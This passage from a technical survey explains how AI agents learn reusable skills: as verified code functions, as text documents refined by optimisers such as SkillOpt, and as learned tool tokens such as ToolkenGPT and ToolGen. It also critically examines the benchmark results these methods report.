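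### Functions for websites and research code

Later systems check each function more closely before adding it to the library. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI) for web browsing. When a language model judges that the agent has completed a task, ASI turns parts of the trajectory into functions such as `search_product`. It then rewrites the trajectory to call them and runs the task again. A new function enters the library only if the task succeeds, the agent has called the function, and every call to it changes the page. ASI also deletes any ordinary actions after the last function call in the rewritten trajectory, because a final step that types in the known answer would let a broken function pass.

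On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.7% without skills, 36.3% with text skills and 40.4% with ASI's functions. ASI's gain over no skills is 7.7 percentage points, which is the relative improvement of 23.5% in the paper's headline result. ASI also reduced the average number of steps from 5.6 to 5.0.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore each website before receiving any user tasks. The agent proposes a skill, practises it, writes it as a Python function, then tests and debugs the function with arguments it makes up. After 160 rounds per site, GPT-4o's score on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% when given the functions GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks from four live websites, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, although one site showed no gain.

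Some agents build tools from existing software. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolMaker, which installs the code published with a research paper and writes a function that performs a requested task. It runs the function on an example, diagnoses any errors and tries again. Twelve of its 15 tools passed every hidden unit test, compared with three of 15 for OpenHands, a general coding agent. ToolMaker's tools cost $0.94 each on average, and those from OpenHands cost $0.15. The tests measure whether each tool works, not whether an agent solves more tasks with it.

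### What code offers over text, and where it breaks

Most functions behave the same way each time, so they are easy to test. A developer could check the equation solver by running `assert solve_equation("3*x + 4 = x + 10", "x") == [3]` after every update. A written instruction can't be tested this way, because the agent may not follow it.

One call to a code function can also replace many steps of reasoning. *Metis* (2026) compares text and code skills built from the same 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. On tasks that GPT-4o solved under every condition, code skills reduced token use by 54% and text skills by 38%, compared with no skills.

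The same rigidity causes trouble when conditions change. ASI's sorting function for one shopping site picks an option from a drop-down menu, but Target's website opens a sidebar instead. One of ToolMaker's protein tools failed on a kind of input missing from its example, and passed once Wölflein and colleagues added that kind to the example. A correct function can also fail if the agent gives it a bad input. To find cookie recipes without nuts, SkillWeaver's agent called the right search function with the term "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results. Code also needs versions, tests and up-to-date dependencies, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes. Agents that run their own code also create security risks.

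*Metis* shows how large the problem can be on new tasks. When the agent returned to the tasks its skills came from, it solved 75.6% of them with code skills and 78.9% with text skills, compared with 63.3% with no skills. The researchers had removed one broken tool by hand before that run. When the agent could use only skills from earlier tasks, its success rate fell to 53.3% with code and 73.3% with text. Many functions were too specific, and some copied mistakes from the trajectory. The agent could ignore bad advice in a text, but it tended to trust a function's empty or wrong result and stop checking.

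*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy et al., 2026) also found that text skills did better than code functions, though by a smaller margin, across 11 models and three benchmarks. Functions that covered a whole task lowered average success by 4.1 points, while text skills of the same scope lowered it by 1.2. Skills for single subtasks raised it by 0.5 points for code and 1.9 for text. Results varied widely between models. In AppWorld, whole-task functions cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 27.3% to 1.0%, whereas subtask functions raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 68.3% to 77.5%, a larger gain than text skills produced. Stronger models may therefore benefit more from code, although Gemini's results on the other two benchmarks were mixed.

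These findings seem to contradict ASI, where code beat text. The likely reason is that ASI verified its skills more strictly. Feng and colleagues discarded functions that failed to load but kept skills from both failed and successful attempts, while ASI kept a function only after it had helped complete a task. Wang and colleagues tested the effects of verification and code separately on WebArena's shopping site. Unverified text skills scored 32.6%, verified skills rewritten as text scored 39.0%, and verified functions that the agent could call scored 40.1%. Most of the advantage thus came from checking the skills rather than from being able to run them. WebArena also has only a few sites, so an agent has many chances to reuse a function written for a particular search box.

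*Metis* proposes writing every skill as text first and turning a plan into code only after the agent has selected it for several tasks. The model that writes the code sees the task requests but not the trajectories, so it can't copy their mistakes. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, GPT-4o solved 60.1% with this system and 51.8% without skills. In a separate test on development tasks, writing code only after repeated use gave 66.7%, writing code after every task gave 63.2%, and keeping everything as text gave 62.3%.

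## How does an optimiser train a skill written in plain language?

An agent may ignore a written rule, so the only way to check a change to a skill document is to run the agent again. SkillOpt, which Microsoft and three Chinese universities released in May 2026, organises this trial and error like neural network training, with batches, a limit on step size and a validation set.

### From prompts to skills

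SkillOpt builds on earlier work on prompt optimisation, the search for wording that raises a model's score. In TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2024, a language model writes a critique of the output of a system made of several model calls. TextGrad passes the critique back through those calls to produce advice on each piece of text that contributed to the output, and a model uses that advice to rewrite the text. The name refers to backpropagation, which sends error signals back through the layers of a neural network.

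GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues (2025), relies more on search. An optimiser model reads whole trajectories, reflects on what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, including any that scores best on at least one practice task. A prompt that solves a rare kind of problem can therefore stay in the pool despite a mediocre average score, and later prompts can build on it. Yang and colleagues note that GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning on several agent tasks.

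Both methods were designed for prompts and other parts of a particular program, whereas a skill document has to work across many tasks and stay short enough to load. Yang and colleagues argue that people and models usually revise skills without limiting the size of a change, checking it on separate tasks or recording failed revisions, all of which SkillOpt does.

### One training step in SkillOpt

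SkillOpt uses two models. The agent's model stays frozen and attempts the tasks, while an optimiser model, GPT-5.5 by default, edits the skill. Each step has six stages:

1. **Rollout.** The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill. The harness records its messages, tool calls, errors and final answers, along with the scores.
2. **Reflection.** The optimiser model separates failures from successes and reads each kind in small groups. From the failures it proposes corrections, and from the successes it proposes habits worth writing down. Its instructions are to look for patterns that several trajectories share, because a single failure tends to suggest a fix for one case.
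3. **Merging.** The optimiser model removes duplicates and contradictions within each set of proposals, then combines the two sets. Corrections take priority over habits.
4. **Ranking.** It ranks the remaining edits, favouring those that address widespread failures, and keeps only as many as the edit budget allows.
5. **Update.** The program applies the edits to a copy of the skill. An edit can add text at the end, insert it after a given passage, replace a passage or delete one.
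6. **Validation gate.** The agent attempts the validation tasks with the new copy. If $s_t$ is the current skill, $\tilde{s}_t$ the edited copy and $J_{\text{val}}$ the average validation score, then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{s}_t & \text{if } J_{\text{val}}(\tilde{s}_t) > J_{\text{val}}(s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A copy must score higher to pass the gate, so a tie leaves the old skill in place. When the gate rejects a copy, its edits and the change in score go into a rejected-edit buffer. The optimiser model receives this buffer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks), so it can avoid proposing the same edits again.

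From the second epoch onwards, each epoch ends with what Yang and colleagues call the slow update. The agent attempts the same 20 training tasks with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and with the current one. The optimiser model compares the results, looking for tasks that improved, got worse, kept failing or kept succeeding. It then writes general guidance into a block of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. The optimiser model also keeps notes for itself, called the meta skill, on which kinds of edit have helped. The agent never sees these notes.

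Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* lists the default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Epochs | 4 |
| Tasks in a rollout batch | 40 |
| Trajectories in a reflection group | 8 |
| Edit budget | 4, falling to 2 along a cosine curve |
| Validation gate | Exact score on the full validation set, ties rejected |
| Slow update | 20 tasks, from the second epoch |

In the paper, guidance from the slow update must pass the validation gate like any other change. According to the project's README, by Yang and colleagues, the current code instead inserts that guidance without testing it unless the user changes a setting.

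### An update with numbers

For SpreadsheetBench, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GraphSkillEvo*, follow SkillOpt's procedure for dividing the data and get 80 training, 40 validation and 280 test tasks. With batches of 40, each epoch has two steps and the whole run has eight. The usual cosine formula for a budget that falls from 4 to 2 over eight steps is

$$L_t = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4-2)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{7}\right), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, 7$$

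which after rounding gives budgets of 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2.

The following first step is invented. The starting skill solves 18 of the 40 validation tasks, or 45%. In the rollout, the agent solves 17 of 40 training tasks and fails 23. Groups of at most eight make three groups of failures and three of successes. Each group may yield up to four edits, so there could be 24 proposals. Suppose the optimiser model makes 11 from failures and seven from successes, and merging reduces these to seven distinct edits. Ranking keeps the top four. One of them might be:

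```json
{"op": "replace",
 "target": "3. Reopen the saved file and check the target cells.",
 "content": "3. Reopen the saved file and check every target cell, including the last row, for blanks."}
```

With all four edits in place, the agent solves 22 validation tasks (55%), so the new version becomes the current skill. In the second step, the agent again solves 22 with the next candidate. The gate rejects this candidate because it only ties with the current skill, and the four new edits go into the buffer.

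The gate tests the edits together, so one harmful edit can get through alongside three useful ones. With 40 tasks, a new version can also easily pass by luck. If the edits had no effect and each outcome were an independent coin toss, the new version would beat the old score about 46% of the time. SkillOpt stores each version's validation score without remeasuring it, so a lucky score also makes it harder for a better candidate to pass later.

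### The main results

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench, ALFWorld, SearchQA (questions with search results to read), OfficeQA (questions about old US Treasury bulletins), DocVQA (questions about images of documents) and LiveMathematicianBench, or LiveMath (multiple-choice questions about mathematical theorems). They ran seven models on all six without a harness, for 42 comparisons, and GPT-5.5 in each of Codex and Claude Code on every benchmark except ALFWorld, for ten more.

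SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 comparisons. The alternatives included TextGrad and GEPA, skills written by experts or by a model in one go, and two other methods that learn skills from trajectories. Trace2Skill condenses the lessons of many trajectories into one skill, while EvoSkill repeatedly revises skills after studying failures. EvoSkill appears only in the ten harness comparisons, and TextGrad, GEPA and Trace2Skill only in the other 42.

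The table gives GPT-5.5's test scores without a harness, in percent:

| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written skill | Best rival | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 (GEPA) | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 (GEPA) | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 (human) | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 90.1 | 90.6 (Trace2Skill) | 91.2 |
| LiveMath | 37.6 | 38.4 | 52.0 (Trace2Skill) | 66.9 |
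| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 (one-shot model) | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 82.3 |

The headline gain of 23.5 points is the difference between the first and last averages. The average gain was 24.8 points in Codex and 19.1 points in Claude Code. The other six models gained between 9.1 and 26.7 points without a harness, and the smallest GPT model, GPT-5.4-nano, gained the most. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4-mini averaged 64.3% with its trained skills, above the 59.7% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored with no skill.

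For GPT-5.5, a short human-written skill provided 14.9 of the 23.5 points that SkillOpt gained. SkillOpt's 8.6-point lead over that skill came largely from LiveMath and falls to 4.7 points without that benchmark. Human-written skills were much less dependable on other models. They lowered the score in 11 of the 42 comparisons without a harness, including ALFWorld for six of the seven models. SkillOpt never scored below the no-skill baseline.

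This comparison favours training in one way. The human-written skills were 145 to 516 tokens long, and nobody revised them after watching the agent fail, while SkillOpt had hundreds or thousands of scored runs to learn from. The experiments do not compare SkillOpt with an expert who had the same trajectories and a few days to revise the text, which would be a harder test.

### Which settings produced the headline scores?

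Three of the six headline GPT-5.5 scores differ from those of the default settings. Yang and colleagues also varied one setting at a time and measured the effect on test scores for three benchmarks. Their default run scored 87.1% on SearchQA, 77.5% on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3% on LiveMath. The headline scores for SearchQA (87.3%) and SpreadsheetBench (80.7%) equal those of a run with a constant edit budget. The headline score for LiveMath (66.9%) equals that of a run with an edit budget of eight.

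The number of LiveMath questions also suggests that the headline score came from a sweep. The headline score of 66.9% is 83 correct answers out of 124, and the default run's 61.3% is 76 out of 124. The no-skill score of 37.6% fits 47 correct answers out of 125, but no whole number out of 124.

Yang and colleagues do not explain how they chose these settings. They state in the README that the paper's numbers came from the defaults, not from the optional settings that users contributed, but the tables contradict this for the three benchmarks. Choosing the settings by validation score would have been legitimate. If they used test scores instead, the test set served as a second validation set, and the winning scores partly reflect luck.

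The effect on the overall result is small. Using the default scores instead of the headline ones on these three benchmarks lowers the average gain from 23.5 to 22.0 points, and SkillOpt still beats the best rival on all three. The largest change is on LiveMath, where its lead over Trace2Skill shrinks from 14.9 to 9.3 points.

The sweeps also show how much scores can vary without an obvious cause. Each sweep is meant to change one setting from the default, so the run with an edit budget of four should be identical to the default run. But it scored 56.5% on LiveMath, while the default run scored 61.3%, a difference of six questions. Repeated runs of the same procedure could easily differ by that much, and the paper offers no other explanation. Microsoft advises users that a cosine schedule tends to beat a constant budget, but in the published sweep the constant budget scored higher on all three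 benchmarks.

### Which parts of SkillOpt matter?

To see what each component contributes, Yang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time, using GPT-5.5 both as the agent's model and as the optimiser model. Test scores are in percent:

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Dynamic edit budget | 85.8 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| No edit budget | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
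| No rejected-edit buffer | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No meta skill | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No meta skill or slow update | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

Every change lowered all three scores, which suggests that the components help. But most of the drops are small compared with the variation between runs. When Sun and colleagues used SkillOpt to train skills for GPT-5.4-nano five times, the SpreadsheetBench scores ranged from 42.9% to 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5 may be more consistent, but a single drop of 1.8 or 4.6 points is weak evidence about any one component.

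The exception is the slow update on SpreadsheetBench. Removing it together with the meta skill lowered the score by 22.5 points, while removing the meta skill alone lowered it by 1.8. On the other two benchmarks, the version without either scored higher than the version that kept only the slow update. The slow update may therefore matter mainly for spreadsheets, or one unlucky run may have made it look more useful than it is.

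Yang and colleagues credit the validation gate with keeping harmful edits out, but none of these experiments removes it to measure how much worse training would be. The experiments do show that validation and test scores tended to rise together across epochs, which supports using the gate to choose a version.

More training data helped much more on SpreadsheetBench than on LiveMath. In a separate experiment with half of the tasks reserved for testing, training on one example gave 47.5% on SpreadsheetBench, and training on the full set gave 78.0%. On LiveMath, the scores were 59.1% and 70.5%. Most of the LiveMath gain therefore came from one example, which suggests that the skill there is mostly general advice about answering such questions. Spreadsheet work seems to involve many separate pitfalls that the training examples have to show the optimiser model.

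A strong optimiser model also helps. Yang and colleagues trained skills for agents running on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, using either GPT-5.5 or the agent's own model as the optimiser. On SpreadsheetBench and SearchQA, the small models achieved 56% to 74% of the gain that GPT-5.5 produced when they edited their own skills. The procedure therefore does more than copy a stronger model's knowledge into a file, although some of the benefit seems to come from that knowledge.

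### What training costs

Training a skill for GPT-5.5 took between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens. Yang and colleagues also report the cost per percentage point gained on the test set. Dividing the total by that cost gives the gain they must have used:

| Benchmark | Training tokens (millions) | Reported tokens per point (millions) | Implied gain (points) | Headline gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
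| SearchQA | 213.8 | 37.9 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 21.4 | 0.6 | 36 | 38.9 |
| OfficeQA | 20.8 | 1.1 | 19 | 39.0 |
| DocVQA | 188.2 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| LiveMath | 23.2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 29.3 |
| ALFWorld | 59.3 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 11.9 |

Rounding can explain the difference for SpreadsheetBench but not for the other five benchmarks. The most likely reason is that the cost figures measure gains from the starting skill, whereas the headline figures measure them from no skill. On ALFWorld, the implied gain of 3.7 points exactly matches the gap between the human-written skill and SkillOpt's. If this is right, the starting skill for OfficeQA was already worth about 20 points, and Yang and colleagues overstate what training did when they attribute the whole 39-point gain on OfficeQA to a single accepted edit.

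The cost table counts accepted updates, each of which can contain several edits. Each benchmark had between one and four accepted updates. The single update for OfficeQA lengthened the skill from 145 to 883 tokens. The final skills ranged from 379 to 1,995 tokens, so they still add little to the context when loaded.

Validation can account for most of the questions the agent answers during training. SearchQA has 400 training and 200 validation questions, so four epochs take 40 steps at 40 training questions per step. The agent answers 1,600 training questions in those steps but up to 8,000 validation questions, because it has to attempt the whole validation set for every candidate. On SpreadsheetBench, both counts are 320. Frequent use of the skill can justify this expense, since the finished document requires no further calls to the optimiser model, but a one-off job rarely would.

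### What related methods change

SkillOpt edits a single file, whereas SkillGrad, by Wang and colleagues, also edits the skill's reference files. It puts advice that applies to most tasks into SKILL.md, and long procedures or unusual cases into the reference files. Agents opened the reference files in 72% of the test runs with GPT-5.4, so material in them can go unread.

SkillGrad also learns from successes. When the agent solves a training task that it failed with the starting skill, the optimiser model compares the two trajectories to see what changed. The model uses a running record of recurring problems, which Wang and colleagues call momentum, to judge whether the skill already covers a problem or needs stronger wording.

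With skills trained by SkillGrad, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the spreadsheet test tasks averaged 71.1% over three training runs, compared with 55.8% with the starting skill and 62.5% with no skill. EvoSkill reached 68.1% and Trace2Skill 65.3%. One SkillGrad run scored 72.5%. Removing momentum lowered that score to 65.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 120, and learning only from failures lowered it to 68.3%, a difference of five. Neither experiment isolates the effect of using reference files. A full run cost about $6.40. Wang and colleagues did not compare SkillGrad with SkillOpt.

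Huang and colleagues use separate loops to optimise a skill's structure and its content. The outer loop chooses the structure using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible decisions and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. Each branch is a change to the structure, such as adding a section or moving material between files. The inner loop rewrites the content to fit the new structure, and the search uses the resulting score to judge the branch.

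On multiple-choice questions about operations research, the best skill scored 93.75%, up from 90.625% for the starting skill. These scores are consistent with 30 and 29 correct answers out of 32, a difference of one question. The search also merged the starting skill's two files into one, the opposite of what SkillGrad encourages. The best layout probably depends on how much material a task needs.

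*SkillAdam* (2026) borrows from Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks that remembers past gradients and adapts the step size. Its memory is an issue tracker, which lists each problem, the fixes already tried and their results. Its edit budget depends on how evenly a change affects different tasks. For each task $i$ in a batch of $n$, let $\delta_i$ be the score with the edited skill minus the score with the current one, and $\bar{\delta}$ the average. The method computes the variance of these differences and mixes it with earlier values:

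$$\hat{V}_t = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\hat{V}_t$$

The next edit budget is then

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \max\left(b_{\min},\ \left\lfloor b_{\text{base}}\left(1 - \min\left(\frac{V_t}{V_{\max}},\,1\right)\right)\right\rfloor\right)$$

where $b_{\text{base}}$ is the largest budget, $b_{\min}$ the smallest, and $V_{\max}$ the variance at which the budget reaches its minimum. For example, take ten tasks, a largest budget of 8, a smallest of 1 and $V_{\max} = 1$, and ignore earlier values. A change that fixes two tasks and breaks none has a variance of 0.18, so the next budget is 6. A change that fixes five and breaks three has the same net gain but a variance of 0.84, and the next budget is 1.

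On five benchmarks with short tasks, *SkillAdam* scored between 0 and 1.1 points higher than SkillOpt. Differences this small could be chance. The SkillOpt figures come from its original paper and include the headline scores on the three benchmarks with sweeps. The lead was larger on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of long shopping and travel tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score was 28.3% for *SkillAdam*, 21.7% for SkillOpt and 15.8% with no skill. The lead over SkillOpt amounts to eight of 120 test cases, six of them in travel planning.

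Training on DeepPlanning also used 67% fewer tokens, 74.0 million instead of 226.6 million. This may be partly because *SkillAdam* has no separate validation set. It tests each change on the batch of tasks that prompted it, which takes few tokens but makes it easier to accept a fix that works only on those tasks.

Sun and colleagues argue that long checklists leave an agent unsure which advice applies at a given moment, so GraphSkillEvo changes the form of the skill. Each skill has general guidance, a list of named steps, and workflows that put the steps in order for each kind of task. A household skill might include the steps "explore object", "take object" and "place object", and several workflows can share a step.

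The training procedure keeps four skills at a time. In each of five rounds, it creates four more, either by revising one skill in light of its failures or by combining parts of two. It then keeps the four with the highest validation scores. Skills with higher scores are somewhat more likely to be chosen for revision or combination, with a 32% chance of selection for the best of the four and 20% for the worst.

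Averaged over three runs, GraphSkillEvo beat SkillOpt by 1.8 points with GPT-5.4, 4.0 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.3 points with GPT-5.4 in Codex. It also used about a quarter fewer training tokens. In a separate test with five runs of each method on GPT-5.4-nano, it averaged 57.6% on SpreadsheetBench against SkillOpt's 48.0%, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). Its leads on SearchQA and DocVQA were smaller and not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. This test is better evidence than most comparisons in the field because it measures how much results vary between training runs.

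Writing the skill as a graph helped most during training. When Sun and colleagues removed the workflows from finished skills, scores fell by 0.8 to 4.5 points, whereas training without the graph format lowered the average on three benchmarks by 7.4 points.

### Where the gradient analogy holds and where it fails

Yang and colleagues describe their comparison with neural network training as "operational rather than decorative", and several parts of it hold. A batch of 40 trajectories is less misleading than a single one, for the same reason that a batch of examples gives a steadier gradient. A validation set guards against overfitting in both cases. Feedback from failures also seems to give the search a useful direction. When Sun and colleagues stopped revising skills from failed trajectories and only combined existing ones, the average score fell from 71.5% to 54.5%, the largest drop in their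 tests. Part of that drop may come from losing a source of new text, rather than from losing the feedback itself.

The analogy fails at the step itself. In numerical training, a small step against the gradient has a predictable effect,

$$L(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2$$

so the error falls by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$ and the gradient. The approximation improves as $\eta$ shrinks. A skill document has no derivative, and even a one-word edit can have a large effect. The spreadsheet skill tells the agent to "write the numbers, not formulas". Changing "not" to "or" would allow the agent to leave formulas whose values the grader cannot read, which could fail a large share of the tasks.

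An edit budget therefore differs from a learning rate because it limits the number of edits, and one edit can change a word or add a page. In Yang and colleagues' sweep, raising the budget from 1 to 16 had no consistent effect, whereas a sixteenfold change in a neural network's learning rate often determines whether training works. With budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, LiveMath scores were 62.1%, 60.5%, 56.5%, 66.9% and 65.3%, and SearchQA scores stayed within 1.5 points of one another.

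The analogy with momentum is looser still. Numerical momentum sums past gradients and shrinks older ones by a fixed factor at each step. SkillGrad's version is a written record that a model consults, and Wang and colleagues state that it involves no arithmetic accumulation or decay. SkillGrad also has no validation gate, and in one run its test accuracy rose to 72.5% after ten rounds, then fell to 70.0% after thirteen. SkillOpt's gate prevents the measured validation score from falling in this way, but a skill that is no better can still pass the gate by scoring well by chance.

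## How can a tool be represented by a learned token?

*ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used gradients instead of text edits to train a model's choice of tools. It gave each tool a token with its own trained vector, so the model could call a calculator by predicting the calculator's token in the same way it predicts a word.

### How tools compete with words

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$. It also stores an output embedding of $d$ numbers for every token in its vocabulary $V$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the token's score. A function called softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. ToolkenGPT appends one vector for each tool in a set $T$ to the output embeddings, so the probability of a word or tool $k$ is

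$$P(k \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_{j \in V \cup T} e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

where $w_k$ is the vector for $k$. Here is an invented example with three words, two tools and $d = 2$. The text so far is "A square room has 16-foot sides, so its area is", and the hidden state is $(2, 1)$.

| Candidate | Vector | Score | Probability without tools | Probability with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
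| "about" | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 31% | 12% |
| "the" | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 19% | 7% |
| "2" | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 51% | 20% |
| Square tool | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | – | 55% |
| Add tool | (0.5, −1) | 0.0 | – | 5% |

If the model picks the square tool, the harness switches to what Hao and colleagues call tool mode. It copies the text into a second prompt that contains example calls to that tool, and the model writes the argument, 16. The harness runs the function, inserts the result, 256, into the original text, and the model continues from there.

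### What training changes

The training data are texts in which a tool could have supplied part of the content. Each text has a matching list of targets:

| Text | the | area | is | 2 | 5 | 6 | square | feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the | area | is | square tool | skip | skip | square | feet |

The model should call the tool where the result begins. The remaining digits don't count, because the tool will supply them. With $t_{<i}$ for the text before position $i$ and $t'_i$ for the target there, the loss is

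$$\mathcal{L}(W_T) = \sum_{i\,:\,t'_i \neq \text{skip}} -\log P(t'_i \mid t_{<i})$$

summed over all the training texts. Only the tool vectors $W_T$ change. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the vector of tool $k$ by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[k = t'_i] - P(k \mid t_{<i})\big)\, h$$

In the example, the correct target, the square tool, has a probability of 55%. An update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its vector to about $(1.09, 0.54)$ and raises its probability to 61%. When the correct target is a word, the same formula pushes every tool vector away from the hidden state, which teaches the model when not to call a tool. The update needs only $h$, which the frozen model computes anyway, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

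The number of trained parameters is the number of tools times the embedding size, $|T| \times d$. For 234 tools and LLaMA-13B, whose embeddings have 5,120 entries, that is about 1.2 million, or less than 0.01% of the model's weights.

Training therefore determines when the agent calls each tool. It does not change the tool's code, whereas AgentOptimizer rewrites that code. It also does not change the model's ability to fill in arguments, which depends on the examples in the second prompt.

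### The experiments of 2023

Hao and colleagues first tested arithmetic with LLaMA-33B. On word problems with large numbers and only four tools, ToolkenGPT solved 33% and ReAct, which lists the tools in the prompt, solved 32%. The gap was wider on FuncQA, a set of harder calculations with 13 tools. ToolkenGPT correctly answered 73% of the 68 one-step questions, and ReAct 57%. On the 60 questions with several steps, the scores were 15% and 6%, a difference of about five questions. Giving ReAct the same tool mode raised its scores only to 60% and 7%, so most of the advantage came from choosing the right tool.

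The second test used 234 tools, each of which looked up one kind of fact in Wikidata, such as the winner of a competition. LLaMA-13B's 2,048-token context could fit examples for only about 30 tools, and prompting failed with more tools than that. The tool vectors had no such limit, but their accuracy depended heavily on their training data. With 30 tools and 40 examples per tool, accuracy was 95% when the examples came from the benchmark's own training set and 52% when ChatGPT wrote them.

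In the third test, the model planned household chores in a simulator, with a token for each action and object. ToolkenGPT completed 68% of 50 test tasks, compared with 38% for the best competing method. The competing methods produced plans that included sitting on a desk, which the simulator forbids. ToolkenGPT had learned from the training plans to choose a chair, although the name of the action does not indicate this rule.

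Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, did slightly better than ToolkenGPT on one-step FuncQA questions (62% against 55%). Training took 40 minutes on eight A100 processors, while ToolkenGPT took two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Better starting points for the vectors

New vectors usually start at random or at the average of the vocabulary, as *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) notes, and a few dozen examples may not move them far enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, start each tool at the average embedding of the words in its name. They also add a penalty to the loss for moving away from that point,

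$$\lambda\, \lVert W_T - W_T^0 \rVert^2$$

where $W_T^0$ contains the starting vectors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy on the four-tool word problems rose from 47.9% for ToolkenGPT to 54.2%. The penalty seems to matter more than the starting point. In a separate comparison, vectors that started from the tools' names scored 46.8%, and those that started from unrelated words scored 45.3%. On FuncQA, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on one-step questions and from 14.7% to 16.2% on multi-step questions. ReAct scored 17.6% on the multi-step questions, and it also beat the original ToolkenGPT on the four-tool problems at all three model sizes. So when the tools fit in the prompt, a separate vector for each one may add little.

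### One token for each of 47,000 tools

The case for learned tokens is stronger when the tools can't fit in the prompt. *NTILC* (2026) puts the average tool definition at about 120 tokens, so 5,000 tools would take up about 600,000 tokens. *ToolGen* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a token to Llama-3-8B for each of 46,985 tools from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services. This enlarged the model's vocabulary from 128,256 to 175,241 entries.

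They then trained all the model's weights, not only the new vectors, in three stages:

1. In memorisation, the model reads a tool's documentation and predicts its token.
2. In retrieval training, it reads a user's request and predicts the tokens of the relevant tools.
3. In agent training, it learns from complete trajectories. It writes a thought and then a tool token, the harness fetches that tool's documentation, and the model fills in the arguments.

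ToolGen's top choice was a relevant tool for 87.7% of requests that needed one tool and 79.0% of requests that combined tools from different categories, compared with 72.3% and 52.0% for a search model trained on ToolBench. This advantage almost disappeared on complete tasks, where ToolGen solved 53.3% and a Llama-3 agent using the search model solved 51.6%. On tasks with tools that had not appeared in the second and third training stages, ToolGen scored 52.7% and the Llama-3 agent 55.0%.

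The model also did not need special tokens to find tools. When Wang and colleagues trained it to write each tool's ordinary name instead, it did slightly better on those two kinds of request, scoring 89.2% and 82.0%. On complete tasks, however, it did better with the tokens, scoring 55.0% against 51.9%, partly because a model that spells out names can invent nonexistent tools. A harness can prevent this by allowing only valid tool tokens when the model chooses a tool.

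Training on so many new tokens lowered the model's average on six general benchmarks from 63.8% to 26.9%. Mixing general instructions into every stage raised that average to 67.4% and the share of completed tasks to 58.8%.

*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of new tokens by giving each tool a short sequence of shared codes. Two sets of 256 codes, for example, can label 65,536 tools with 512 new tokens. Tools that agents often use together tend to share codes, so a weather tool and an air quality tool might both start with the same one. This raised the share of top choices that were relevant from 81.0% to 88.0% on requests across categories. ToolWeaver also reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text less than ToolGen did. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 6.3 for the original Llama-3-8B, 25.4 for ToolWeaver and 104.5 for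 ToolGen.

### Does the model know what its tools do?

ToolBench's test requests closely resemble its training requests, and both are long and spell out every detail. Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSense*, repeated ToolGen's first two stages on the smaller model Gemma3-4B and added 500 short requests of the kind people actually type. The table shows how often, in percent, the right tools were among the top 50 candidates:

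| Method | ToolBench requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool tokens, trained on ToolBench requests | 95.7 | 43.8 |
| Tool tokens, trained on short requests | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| Embedding search | 47.0 | 55.6 |
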